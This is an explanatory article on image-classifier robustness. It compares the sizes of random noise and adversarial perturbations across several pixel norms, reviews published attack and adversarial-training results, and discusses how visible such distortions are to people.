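# Random noise and adversarial perturbations: how their sizes compare, and whether adversarial distortions occur in the physical world

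## What are random noise and adversarial perturbations, and how is their size measured?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "ostrich" or "panda". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. A training program sets the adjustable numbers in a network, called weights, by working through many labelled pictures. Random noise makes a picture grainy, but a good network usually still gives the right label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that someone who can do calculations with the network can find a change to the picture, often one that people barely notice, that makes the label wrong. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example.

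Random noise and adversarial perturbations can both be added to the same picture, so their sizes can be compared. Which is bigger depends on how size is measured, and research papers use several measures.

### Pictures as lists of numbers

A digital picture is a grid of pixels. In a colour picture, each pixel has three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Ordinary image files store each as a whole number from 0 to 255, and one step on that scale is called a grey level. Researchers usually divide by 255, so that the values run from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on).

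*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) treats a colour picture h pixels high and w pixels wide as a list of 3hw values. The length of the list is usually called d. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, d is 3 × 224 × 224, or 150,528.

Each such list is a point in a space with d dimensions, and a change to the picture is an arrow from one point to another, with a length and a direction. The classifier is a function that gives each point one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines the decision boundary between two classes as the set of points where their scores are equal. An arrow that crosses the boundary around the correct class changes the label.

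### Two kinds of change

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) defines random noise as noise that is statistically independent of both the picture and the classifier. The standard example is Gaussian noise, which adds to each value in the picture a separate random draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation s. Fawzi and colleagues instead pick a direction at random, with all directions equally likely, and increase the size of the perturbation in that direction until the label changes. For a picture with 150,528 values, the two methods are nearly equivalent, because Gaussian noise also points in a random direction and its length hardly varies from draw to draw.

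A distortion is structured if the changes it makes to different pixels depend on one another, whether a dirty lens or an attacker produced it. A blur or a shadow is structured, and so is not random noise in this sense, because it changes neighbouring pixels together.

An adversarial perturbation is a change computed to make a particular model, or group of models, give a wrong answer. The same change can therefore be adversarial for one network and harmless for another. Its size must also be limited, because otherwise an attacker could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a bus, and "bus" would be the right answer. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026) sets the limit at half the distance between the classes. It also briefly argues that adversarial perturbations must be rare among all possible small changes, because if they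 were common, a few draws of random noise would produce one.

Researchers use "noise" and "perturbation" inconsistently. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, define a perturbation as "the noise" that an attacker adds to a clean image, and Fawzi and colleagues call an adversarial perturbation "worst-case noise". *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) reserves "noise" for corruption that is non-malicious or non-optimal, which avoids much confusion.

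### How a search finds an adversarial perturbation

Training uses a number called the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The training program computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then shifts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each *pixel value*, and shifts the pixel values to raise the loss. The list of these d sensitivities is the gradient with respect to the input.

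The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It ignores how large each sensitivity is and keeps only its sign. Every pixel value then moves by the same small amount, written ε, up or down according to that sign:

perturbation = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the picture)

It takes a single step, so it is fast but somewhat crude. The gradient describes the loss only near the starting picture, so a large step can overshoot. The usual refinement is to take many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and trimming back any value that has changed by more than the limit. Wang and colleagues set the limit at 16 grey levels per value and take ten steps of 1.6 grey levels. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the same pattern.

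These searches all fix the size of the perturbation and maximize the error. Szegedy and colleagues instead fix a chosen wrong label and search for the smallest perturbation that produces it, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The distance to the nearest error is the length of the smallest perturbation that produces any wrong label.

For a neural network, nobody can compute the exact distance to the nearest error with a reasonable amount of computation. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) note this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* and report the nearest error that PGD could find. A published distance is therefore normally an upper bound, which a better search can lower. For example, Carlini and Wagner report that their attacks found smaller perturbations than earlier methods in every comparison on ordinary networks. So if an experiment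 finds that adversarial perturbations are small next to random noise, the true gap is at least as wide as the measured one.

### What the searcher has to know

To compute the gradient directly, an attacker needs the network's architecture and all of its weights. Security researchers call this level of access the white-box setting, and Carlini and Wagner assume it throughout. Adding random noise requires no knowledge of the network. The white-box assumption is realistic for a model whose weights are public, but usually not for a model inside somebody else's product. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, treats full knowledge mainly as a way of testing a system against the worst case.

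An attacker without the model's weights can, for example, send the model many slightly different pictures and work from the class scores it returns, or from the label alone if it returns no scores. NIST notes that recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

Another option is to compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it carries over to the target. This is called transfer, and it sometimes works. Wang and colleagues measured it on an ImageNet-compatible set of 1,000 pictures, ImageNet being a large collection of labelled photographs, with a network called ResNet-50 as the substitute. For the basic many-step search, the attack success rate, here the share of altered pictures that a model labels wrongly, was 99.6% on ResNet-50 itself. For the same altered pictures, it was 36.5% on VGG-16, another convolutional network, and 7.5% on ViT, a vision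 transformer with a quite different design.

The crude one-step method succeeded 49.2% of the time on ResNet-50, the model its perturbations were computed for, and 54.6% on VGG-16. It did worse than the many-step search on ResNet-50 but better on VGG-16. A search that fits one network very closely seems to pick up details that other networks do not share. Methods built for transfer are designed to avoid this, and the best of them do much better. One that the benchmark lists as GRA reached 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on ViT. All of these figures use the fairly generous limit of 16 grey levels and count any wrong label as a success.

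### Three measures of size

For any change to a picture:

- The **L2 size** is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It is the ordinary length of the arrow.
- The **maximum change**, or L-infinity size, is the largest change to any single value.
- The **RMS change** (root mean square) is the L2 size divided by the square root of d. It is the typical change per value.

The picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The square root of that number is about 388, and nearly every conversion means multiplying or dividing by 388. If every value moves by 8 grey levels, some up and some down, each change is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the 0 to 1 scale. Because all the changes are equally large, this is both the maximum change and the RMS change. The L2 size is 8/255 × 388, or about 12.2.

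At d = 150,528, Gaussian noise of standard deviation s has an RMS change of about s, and so an L2 size of about s × 388. The L2 size varies by only about 0.2% from one noise sample to the next. Real image files cut values off at black and white, which makes the noise slightly smaller than the formula gives. The maximum change is around 4.5 times s, because a few of the roughly 150,000 values drawn from the bell curve fall far from its center.

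| Change to a 224 by 224 colour picture (0 to 1 scale) | Maximum change | RMS change | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8 grey levels | 0.031 | 0.031 | 12.2 |
| Gaussian noise, s = 0.031 | about 0.14 | 0.031 | 12.2 |
| A patch of 7 by 7 pixels turns from black to white | 1.0 | 0.031 | 12.1 |
| One value moves by 8 grey levels | 0.031 | 0.00008 | 0.031 |
| Gaussian noise, s = 0.1 | about 0.45 | 0.1 | 38.8 |

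The top three rows have nearly the same L2 size but would look very different. The first and fourth rows have the same maximum change, although one alters the whole picture and the other alters a single number in it. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) criticizes the maximum change for this reason, because it gives a shift in one corner pixel the same size as that shift across the entire image. Carlini and Wagner say that no such measure perfectly matches what people perceive.

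The choice of measure can also bias a comparison with random noise. Gaussian noise with the same L2 size as the 8-grey-level change exceeds 8 grey levels at many pixels, and its maximum change is several times larger. Noise that moves each value by exactly 8 grey levels, up or down at random, matches a one-step adversarial perturbation on all three measures, so it is the cleaner control.

### Converting between papers

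The published figures need care, because both the scale and the measure change from paper to paper and sometimes within one.

Goodfellow and colleagues report attacks with ε of .007, .25 and .1, each on a different scale. The .007 is one grey level on the input scale of a network called GoogLeNet; on a 0 to 1 scale, one grey level is about .004. The .25 applies to handwritten digits on a 0 to 1 scale, where it equals 64 grey levels. The .1 applies to small colour pictures that preprocessing had rescaled to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

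Papers on universal perturbations, which are single perturbations that change the label of most pictures, also report size in different ways. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) gives the popular limit as 10/255, while *Fast-UAP* (2019) writes its own limit as 10. *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (2019) divides the L2 size of the perturbation by the average L2 size of a whole picture, which for ImageNet is 50,135 on the 0 to 255 scale. The 8-grey-level change has an L2 size of about 3,100 on that scale, or roughly 6% by this measure.

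The names of these measures can also be misleading. Carlini and Wagner describe the L2 distance as "root-mean-square", but their formula does not divide by the number of values, so their figures are L2 sizes. Szegedy and colleagues do divide by that number, so their "distortion" is an RMS change. The package *Foolbox* (2017) divides by the number of values but takes no square root, which gives the square of the RMS change. Conveniently, it first divides every value by the width of the allowed range, so the result does not depend on the scale of the values.

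An L2 size also means little without the picture's dimensions. Ford and colleagues give the example of CIFAR-10, a collection of colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, for which d is 3,072 and its square root is about 55. Gaussian noise with s = 0.1 has an L2 size of 5.54 on these pictures and 38.8 on the larger picture. Conversely, an L2 size of 1 is a typical change of 4.6 grey levels per value on the small picture and two thirds of a grey level on the large one.

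None of these measures depends on where a distortion came from. A distortion can have an L2 size of 12.2 whether a program wrote it into an image file or a lens and sensor produced it. Researchers can measure on a computer, using stored pictures, how large a distortion must be before the classifier errs. But even a very small size is no evidence that a camera or an ordinary scene ever produces that distortion, or that a person can create it on purpose in the physical world.

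## How much smaller are adversarial perturbations than the random noise a classifier tolerates?

For ordinary image classifiers, random noise usually has to be tens or hundreds of times larger than an adversarial perturbation to have the same effect. The ratio depends on the images, the model, the quality of the search for adversarial perturbations, and the type of comparison. Some researchers fix the size of the change and compare error rates, while others fix the outcome, such as a changed label, and compare the sizes that produce it. Comparing error rates at equal size shows that direction matters, but not how much larger the noise would have to be.

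### Handwritten digits

Szegedy and colleagues made early measurements of both types. They worked largely with MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel grey images of handwritten digits, so d is 784 and its square root is 28. They trained six small models and used L-BFGS, a standard optimization routine, to search for the smallest perturbation of each training picture that would make the model misclassify it. The average RMS change ranged from 0.058, for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, to 0.14, for a linear classifier deliberately weakened with a heavy penalty on its weights. On the 0 to 255 scale, that is 15 to 36 grey levels.

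Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is nearly twice as large as the adversarial perturbations for the 100-unit network, yet the network made no errors on its training pictures with this noise added. At a standard deviation of 0.3, the noise is about five times as large as the perturbations, and the network misclassified 5% of the pictures. The weakened linear classifier had error rates of 18.3% and 22.7% at these two noise levels, compared with 21.2% on clean pictures, so the noise made little difference there either.

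Accuracy on training pictures can overstate how well a network handles new ones, because the network was trained on the correct labels. In another experiment, Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on half of the MNIST training pictures and tested them on pictures that none of the networks had seen. The 100-unit network misclassified 2% of the clean test pictures and 2.6% of those with noise of 0.1.

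This experiment also has the fairest comparison in the paper, because the adversarial perturbations were enlarged to an RMS change of 0.1, the same as the noise. Perturbations computed for the 100-unit network then made it misclassify 100% of the pictures. The same perturbations produced error rates of 98% in a differently shaped network trained on the same half of the data and 43% in a network trained on the other half. Gaussian noise of this size gave all three networks error rates between 2.6% and 2.8%.

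Szegedy and colleagues found that a digit classifier still labeled 51% of images correctly after they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which leaves the digits hardly readable to a person. Guessing among ten digits would get about 10% right. This noise is 17 times as large as the smallest average adversarial perturbation in their experiments. That ratio may be too high, because noise this strong pushes many pixel values past black or white. If those values were cut off, the true RMS change was only about 0.5, or roughly nine times the adversarial size.

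Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, ran a similar search on four MNIST networks, one of them convolutional, and reached error rates of at least 99.6% with average distortions of 0.084 to 0.098. These are probably RMS changes, because they follow the earlier procedure and get similar numbers, but their formula for distortion has no square root, and a literal reading would put the RMS change near 0.3. They used one search setting for a whole set of pictures instead of tuning it for each one, which makes the perturbations somewhat larger than necessary.

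They then added random noise to the adversarial examples, hoping to move each picture out of the region of error. With Gaussian noise of 0.1 at the input and in the hidden layers, the convolutional network labelled a little over 35% of them correctly. Random noise of about the same size as the adversarial perturbations therefore failed to undo most of them. Blurring worked better, recovering the right label for more than half, but it lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about three percentage points.

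Gu and Rigazio trained an extra network to clean up adversarial pictures before they reached the classifier, which cut the error rate on existing adversarial examples to below 10%. But the combined system was easier to fool than the classifier alone. A new search against both networks together succeeded with distortions of only 0.038 to 0.051, roughly half the original size.

### Photographs

The perturbations for photographs are much fainter. Szegedy and colleagues took 64 examples for AlexNet, an influential photograph classifier of the time, and searched for changes that would make it answer "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065, or 1.7 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The figure caption that reports this average doesn't give the scale, but 0 to 1 is very likely right. The search keeps pixel values in that range, and the figure magnifies the differences tenfold, which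 would be pointless if they averaged only 0.0065 of a grey level.

For a 224 by 224 pixel image, this corresponds to an L2 size of about 2.5. The smallest MNIST average, 0.058, corresponds to an L2 size of 1.6. The AlexNet perturbation has the larger L2 size, but it is spread over 192 times as many values, so each value changes far less.

Szegedy and colleagues gave no noise figure for AlexNet. Fawzi and colleagues made the comparison differently, by restricting the search for adversarial perturbations. For each of 1,000 pictures, they picked a random set of directions, equal in number to 1% of all the dimensions, and searched only among combinations of those. For two ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, the smallest perturbation they could find this way was on average 10.4 times as long as the smallest one found without the restriction, compared with the factor of 10 that their geometrical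 formula predicts.

For a single random direction, as in random noise, the same formula gives the square root of d, or roughly 400 for ImageNet pictures. The claim that random noise must be hundreds of times larger than an adversarial perturbation comes from this figure, and it is mostly an extrapolation. The averages that Fawzi and colleagues measured go no lower than 1% of the dimensions, and for fully random noise they show one photograph, a cauliflower that VGG-F labels "artichoke" once the noise is strong enough. Still, the formula was within about 10% of the measured average in every case they tried.

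### One pattern for every picture

Each of these perturbations is made for a single picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern that changes the labels of many pictures. Their program starts with a blank pattern and goes through a collection of pictures. Whenever the current pattern doesn't change a picture's label, the program adds the smallest extra change that would, then shrinks the pattern back to the size limit if it has grown too large. It stops when the pattern works on a large enough share of the collection.

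A universal pattern can be compared cleanly with random noise because neither is fitted to the picture it is added to. On a network called CaffeNet, a universal pattern with an L2 size of 2,000 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 5 grey levels per value, changed the label of 85% of the validation photographs. Random patterns of the same L2 size changed the label of 10%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested patterns in between. They computed the nearest-error perturbation for many photographs, extracted the 100 directions that best summarized these perturbations, and mixed those directions at random. At the same length, such a mixture changed the label of nearly 38% of new photographs. They also took an adversarial perturbation computed for one randomly chosen photograph, scaled it to the same length, and added it to all the others. It changed far fewer labels than the universal pattern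 did.

They estimate that random noise would need a size of about 20,000 to change most labels on its own, or around 52 grey levels per value. That is ten times the size of the universal pattern, which works on most photographs at about 5 grey levels per value. They calculated the noise figure from the square-root formula and did not measure it. Running the formula backwards gives about 0.13 of a grey level per value for a perturbation fitted to a single photograph. These sizes are for one family of pictures. An attacker who wants to save the picture as an ordinary file, in whole grey levels, will usually need more than 0.13.

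With the same L2 limit, universal patterns computed for five networks other than CaffeNet changed between 82.0% and 90.3% of labels. With a maximum change of 10 grey levels, the range across all six networks was 77.8% to 93.7%. A pattern computed for VGG-19 changed more than half the labels on every other network tested. Extra training on pictures with universal patterns added helped only a little. After VGG-F was retrained this way, a newly computed pattern still changed 76.2% of its labels, down from 93.7%, and further rounds brought no improvement. These rates count all changed labels, including those of some pictures that the network had wrong to begin with.

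In *NoiseCAM*, Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues (2023) drew Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation as each adversarial perturbation they found for VGG-16, which makes the L2 sizes nearly equal. They also tested versions from a quarter to four times the original strength. They report that the noise disturbed the network's internal activity but did not easily cause a wrong label. In one example, VGG-16 labels a space shuttle "lampshade" after the adversarial change but still labels it "space shuttle" after the matched noise.

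This agrees with the other results, but the 10% against 85% on CaffeNet is much better evidence. Tan and colleagues give no error rate for the noise, and their testing tool, DLFuzz, found adversarial examples within its size limit for only 48% of 5,000 photographs, a poor success rate for an attack with full access to the network.

### Current models

The usual test today is AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that needs no tuning by hand. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to a vision-transformer version of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with written descriptions. Across 14 collections of pictures, CLIP labelled 62.03% of clean pictures correctly. When AutoAttack could change each pixel value by at most one grey level, that fell to 0.05%. Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 attack on GoogLeNet already used changes that small, so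 more than a decade of progress in vision models has not made an ordinary one safe from them.

One grey level is more than enough for a good attack on many ordinary models. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on 100 of the ImageNet classes dropped from 79.00% to 45.92% under perturbations of size 0.25. The results table doesn't specify the attack or the measure of size. The sizes are almost certainly L2, because they go up to 3, which makes no sense as a maximum change on a 0 to 1 scale. An L2 size of 0.25 is about 0.16 of a grey level per value.

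The main defence is adversarial training, in which the training program keeps computing new adversarial examples and teaches the network to label them correctly. In the same table, a ResNet-50 trained against perturbations of size 3 got 47.54% right at that size. The ordinary network had about the same accuracy at size 0.25, where the perturbations are one-twelfth as large. On clean pictures, the adversarially trained network was nine points less accurate than the ordinary one.

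Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected AutoAttack results for 186 adversarially trained models from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The best ImageNet model, a Swin-L transformer, has 78.80% accuracy on clean pictures and 62.12% when AutoAttack can change each value by up to 4 grey levels. The 30 ImageNet models average 46.69% under attack. On the small pictures of CIFAR-10, the best model's accuracy falls from 93.6% to 75.28% when each value can change by up to 8 grey levels. With an L2 limit of 0.5 instead, about 2.3 grey levels per value, the best result is 87.28%. The newest model on the list dates from 2024, so better results may exist.

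Adversarial training has worked much less well for CLIP. Xing and colleagues' best model against changes of one grey level classified 37.74% of images correctly under AutoAttack, but only 20.35% at two grey levels and 3.98% at four. They trained it only against changes of one grey level, which probably explains some of the drop.

Their results also show why a robustness figure means little without the name of the attack. They retested TGA-ZSR, an earlier defence for CLIP, again at one grey level. It classified 37.93% of images correctly under ten steps of projected gradient descent, which made it one of the best defences in the comparison. Its accuracy fell to 0.07% under AutoAttack, which found small perturbations that the weaker attack had missed.

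For recent models, there is less evidence about tolerance to random noise than about adversarial perturbations. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) finds that vision transformers generally withstand common distortions better than ResNets, and that DINOv2, a large model trained on pictures without labels, is more stable under Gaussian noise than a CLIP model of the same design. These findings rank models by how far their outputs shift, so they don't give the number of grey levels of noise each model tolerates. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes the literature as conflicting on whether transformers also resist adversarial perturbations better, and cites a comparison under a single training setup that found transformers and convolutional networks about equally robust.

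### The sizes side by side

The table gives the main figures in common units. For attacks that limit the maximum change, the RMS change and L2 size are upper bounds. L2 sizes are on the 0 to 1 scale and assume that photographs are 224 by 224 pixels. Arrows go from accuracy on clean pictures to accuracy under attack.

| Model and pictures | Change | RMS change | Grey levels | L2 size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
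| 100-unit network, MNIST | Adversarial (L-BFGS) | 0.058 | 15 | 1.6 | 0% right |
| 100-unit network, MNIST | Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 26 | 2.8 | 100% right (training pictures) |
| MNIST classifier | Gaussian noise, before any cut-off | 1.0 | 255 | 28 | 51% right |
| AlexNet, photographs | Adversarial (L-BFGS), chosen label | 0.0065 | 1.7 | 2.5 | labelled "ostrich" |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | Adversarial, one picture | 0.0005 | 0.13 | 0.20 | label changes (estimate) |
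| CaffeNet, ImageNet | Universal pattern | 0.020 | 5 | 7.8 | 85% of labels change |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | Random pattern | 0.020 | 5 | 7.8 | 10% of labels change |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | Random pattern | 0.20 | 52 | 78 | most labels change (estimate) |
| ResNet-50, 100 ImageNet classes | Adversarial (attack not named) | 0.0006 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 79.0% → 45.9% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | Adversarial (attack not named) | 0.0077 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 69.9% → 47.5% |
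| CLIP, 14 collections | AutoAttack | up to 0.004 | up to 1 | up to 1.5 | 62.0% → 0.05% |
| CLIP, adversarially trained | AutoAttack | up to 0.004 | up to 1 | up to 1.5 | 55.8% → 37.7% |
| Swin-L, adversarially trained, ImageNet | AutoAttack | up to 0.016 | up to 4 | up to 6.1 | 78.8% → 62.1% |
| Best CIFAR-10 model, adversarially trained | AutoAttack | up to 0.031 | up to 8 | up to 1.7 | 93.6% → 75.3% |

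There is no sign that the gap has narrowed for models with ordinary training. In 2016, the estimated L2 size of an adversarial perturbation for CaffeNet was about 0.20. In 2025, a perturbation of 0.25 was enough to make ResNet-50 misclassify two fifths of the images it had classified correctly. The comparison is rough because the networks, images and methods differ, but it doesn't suggest a large improvement in resistance to adversarial perturbations. If newer models also tolerate more random noise, as the ranking of transformers above ResNets suggests, the gap may have grown.

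Adversarial training has clearly increased the size of the perturbations needed to fool a classifier, about twelvefold in the ResNet-50 example, but it may not have changed their ratio to the random noise the classifier tolerates. If the square-root formula also holds for these networks, their tolerance for random noise rises in proportion to the distance to the nearest error, and the ratio is unchanged. Testing this would require measuring the effects of both noise and attacks on the same adversarially trained models, in the same units. Bunzel reports accuracy only under AutoAttack and cautions that results may differ for other kinds of corruption.

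## Can people see distortions of these sizes?

People can't see a change of one grey level per value in most pictures. They can often see an adversarial perturbation of 4 or 8 grey levels, the usual limits in robustness tests, if they look carefully, especially in smooth areas and with the original for comparison. Visibility also depends on the pattern, the picture under it and the viewing conditions, so no single number separates visible from invisible perturbations.

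### What makes a change visible

The eye responds mainly to contrast, the difference in light between a spot and its surroundings as a share of the average light. The contrast threshold is the smallest contrast that people detect at a fixed success rate. In *Psychophysical thresholds and digital camera sensitivity*, Xiao, Farrell and Wandell (2005) measured this threshold for random noise. They showed three observers two plain grey disks side by side, added Gaussian noise to one, and asked which one it was. Observers were right 82% of the time when the standard deviation of the noise was 3 to 5% of the disk's average luminance, the physical measure of light coming from a surface. As a percentage of luminance, this threshold stayed roughly constant while the background became about 700 times brighter.

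Converting this to grey levels means relating light to pixel value. The light from an ordinary screen rises roughly as the pixel value to the power 2.2, so a 1% change in the value changes the light by about 2.2%. The threshold is then about 1 grey level at a dark value of 60, about 2 to 3 at mid-grey (128), and about 3 to 4.5 at a bright value of 200. These figures assume the same noise in red, green and blue. Independent noise in each colour partly cancels out in the total light, so its threshold is about 1.5 times higher by the formula that Xiao and colleagues use.

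Visibility also depends on how fine the pattern is. Vision researchers measure this as spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles in one degree of the visual field. Winkler and Süsstrunk, in *Visibility of Noise in Natural Images*, found that people detected noise of 5 to 10 cycles per degree at lower energy than white noise, which mixes all frequencies, while noise of 10 to 20 cycles per degree needed more energy. For coloured noise, *Determining Visibility Thresholds for Spatial and Spatiotemporal Chromatic Noise* (2019) also reports that sensitivity drops quickly at high frequencies and differs only slightly between still and moving patterns.

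Moving twice as far from a screen doubles the number of cycles per degree, which makes pixel-by-pixel noise harder to see. Smaller pixels also make it harder to see, while zooming in makes it easier. The laboratory screens in these noise experiments had only 24 to 30 pixels per degree, so the same noise would probably be harder to see on a sharp modern phone.

Texture hides noise, an effect called masking. Winkler and Süsstrunk added noise to grey photographs and asked observers to find it, with no time limit. Observers could detect weaker noise on plain grey than on any other test image. In the photographs, the weakest noise they could detect depended on the local variation in the smoothest square of the noisy region, measuring about 9 by 9 pixels. For white noise, their fitted line implies that if the smoothest square has ten times as much local variation, the noise can be about 5.5 times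 stronger before people notice it.

Winkler and Süsstrunk's observers said they looked for the spot where the noise was easiest to see. The measurements are consistent with this. When the noise covered a wider area, people needed more total noise energy to detect it, so the noise outside that spot contributed little to detection. People may therefore notice a distortion because of one small patch, whereas the L2 size adds up the changes across the whole image.

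Viewing time probably matters as well, though none of these experiments varied it for noise. In *A psychophysical performance-based approach to the quality assessment of image processing algorithms* (2022), Baker, Summers and colleagues showed three observers two different photographs for a tenth of a second each and asked which one contained white noise. The threshold was about 4 grey levels on a screen whose light output was proportional to pixel value, equivalent to about 2 at mid-grey on an ordinary screen. A pilot observer's thresholds were about a fifth lower when the same photograph appeared in both positions.

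The threshold for photographs is close to the one for plain grey, even though photographs should hide more noise. One likely reason is that Baker and colleagues halved the photographs' contrast beforehand, which weakens the texture. They report the threshold as a signal-to-noise ratio of 18 decibels, but their formula contains an extra square root. The standard formula gives 36 decibels. Applying the standard formula to the published figure would give a threshold of 32 grey levels, which is eight times too high.

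### Pixel norms and human judgement

The L2 size and the maximum change are both pixel norms, formulas that combine the changes at all pixels into one number. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether these numbers match human judgement. They showed people altered thumbnails from MNIST and CIFAR-10 that were equally far from the original by a pixel norm, and found that people could put them in different categories. An image can therefore be close to the original by a pixel norm and still look like something else.

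A distortion can also change many pixel values while people hardly notice it. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation or shift.

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) objected that recognizing a thumbnail is a different task from noticing a small change in a normal-sized picture. They used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a distortion step by step and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks.

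Eight of the ten distortions moved a chosen set of values towards mid-grey, all by the same amount. The other two were adversarial perturbations, one from the fast gradient sign method and one from PGD. The table gives some of the median results, with the noise thresholds for comparison.

| Distortion | Just noticeable at (grey levels per changed value) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| White noise on plain mid-grey | about 2 to 3 (ordinary screen) | Xiao and colleagues |
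| White noise on photographs, shown for 0.1 seconds | about 2 (ordinary screen) | Baker and colleagues |
| PGD perturbation, macaw | 2.0 (RMS) | Sen and colleagues |
| Fast gradient sign perturbation, panda | 4.0 | Sen and colleagues |
| All values moved towards mid-grey, macaw | 8.5 | Sen and colleagues |
| Rectangle of 101 by 101 pixels, cat | 12 | Sen and colleagues |
| Rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels, cat | 35 | Sen and colleagues |
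| 288 red values around the eyes, cat | 37 | Sen and colleagues |
| 288 red values at random places, cat | 62 | Sen and colleagues |

The two macaw results directly test whether L2 size predicts how visible a distortion is. Both distortions cover the whole picture, but participants noticed the PGD perturbation at less than a quarter of the L2 size at which they noticed the loss of contrast.

The distortions in the last two rows of the table each change 288 values by equal amounts, so when that amount is the same for both, every pixel norm gives them the same size. People still noticed the change much sooner around the cat's eyes, where they tend to look, so no pixel norm, including L2, fully captures what people see. The best approximation to perception that Sen and colleagues found, the cube root of the sum of the cubed changes, did not fit well either. Of the 27 highly cited papers they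 found using pixel norms, half did so because other papers had, and none gave evidence that the norms match perception.

Two distortions of the same size can differ in how easy they are to see. In a photograph with trees on one side and clear sky on the other, a random change of 4 grey levels up or down to each pixel in a patch of leaves is hard to see. Brightening an equally large rectangle of sky by 4 grey levels has the same L2 size and the same maximum change, but it is easier to see because it leaves a faint box with straight edges on an empty background.

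### Are 4 and 8 grey levels invisible?

The most direct evidence is the panda result, which used the fast gradient sign perturbation. This perturbation's maximum and typical changes are nearly equal, and the median participant just noticed it at 4 grey levels, the usual limit in ImageNet tests. The usual CIFAR-10 limit is 8 grey levels, which is also well above the thresholds for noise on plain grey. CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that people usually enlarge them, which makes the pattern coarser and probably easier to see.

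So a change of 4 grey levels is borderline, and a change of 8 is often visible, though it can also go unnoticed, as the macaw's loss of contrast did. Larger limits, such as the 10 common for universal patterns and the 16 used in tests of transfer, are even harder to call invisible.

People are unusually sensitive to distortion in Sen and colleagues' task because they watch the distortion grow and can step back to the original. Someone who sees only the altered picture may notice nothing, or may notice some grain and blame a poor camera or heavy compression. Distortions within the limits probably leave the object recognizable and the picture unsuspicious at a glance, but they may still be visible.

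### What perceptual metrics add and miss

A perceptual metric is a formula for the difference between two pictures that is meant to match human judgement better than a pixel norm does. The simplest ones correct for masking, which makes changes harder to see in busy areas. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2018) divides the change at each pixel by the standard deviation of the pixels around it, then adds up the results, so a change counts for less in a busy area. In its one example photograph, the same change to ten pixels is hard to find on a cluttered desk but noticeable on a plain black bag.

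The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures, usually patch by patch. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both pictures through a neural network trained to classify photographs, rescales the activity at several layers, and measures the distance between the two pictures' activity. The weight given to each part of the activity is fitted to people's choices about which of two distorted pictures is closer to an original.

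LPIPS matches human judgments of ordinary distortions better than SSIM or L2 size does. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) therefore limits adversarial perturbations using a version of LPIPS without the fitted weights. This limit allows changes that have a large pixel norm but look minor.

The weakness of LPIPS is that it depends on the kind of network that adversarial perturbations fool. appliedAI, a German AI organization, tested this weakness with PGD perturbations of up to about 13 grey levels, computed for VGG-16. For comparison, it added perturbations computed for other pictures, which look similar to the adversarial ones. VGG-16 mislabelled 99% of the adversarial pictures and 7.2% of the comparison pictures.

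When LPIPS used the network VGG-16, it generally rated the adversarial pictures as further from the originals than the comparison pictures were. The difference almost disappeared when LPIPS used AlexNet, but it remained for a different type of attack that limits how much brightness moves between pixels. In the end, appliedAI concluded that human surveys are still necessary. It judged the similarity of the two sets by eye and did not survey people, so the test shows that LPIPS responds to something besides visible change but does not measure exactly how far its ratings are from human ones.

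An attacker can also target the similarity metric. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) starts with pairs of pictures in which the one people judge closer to a reference also gets the better metric score. Perturbations that people cannot see often reverse the order of the scores. Sen and colleagues found that SSIM and distances inside a deep network also did not match their participants' judgements.

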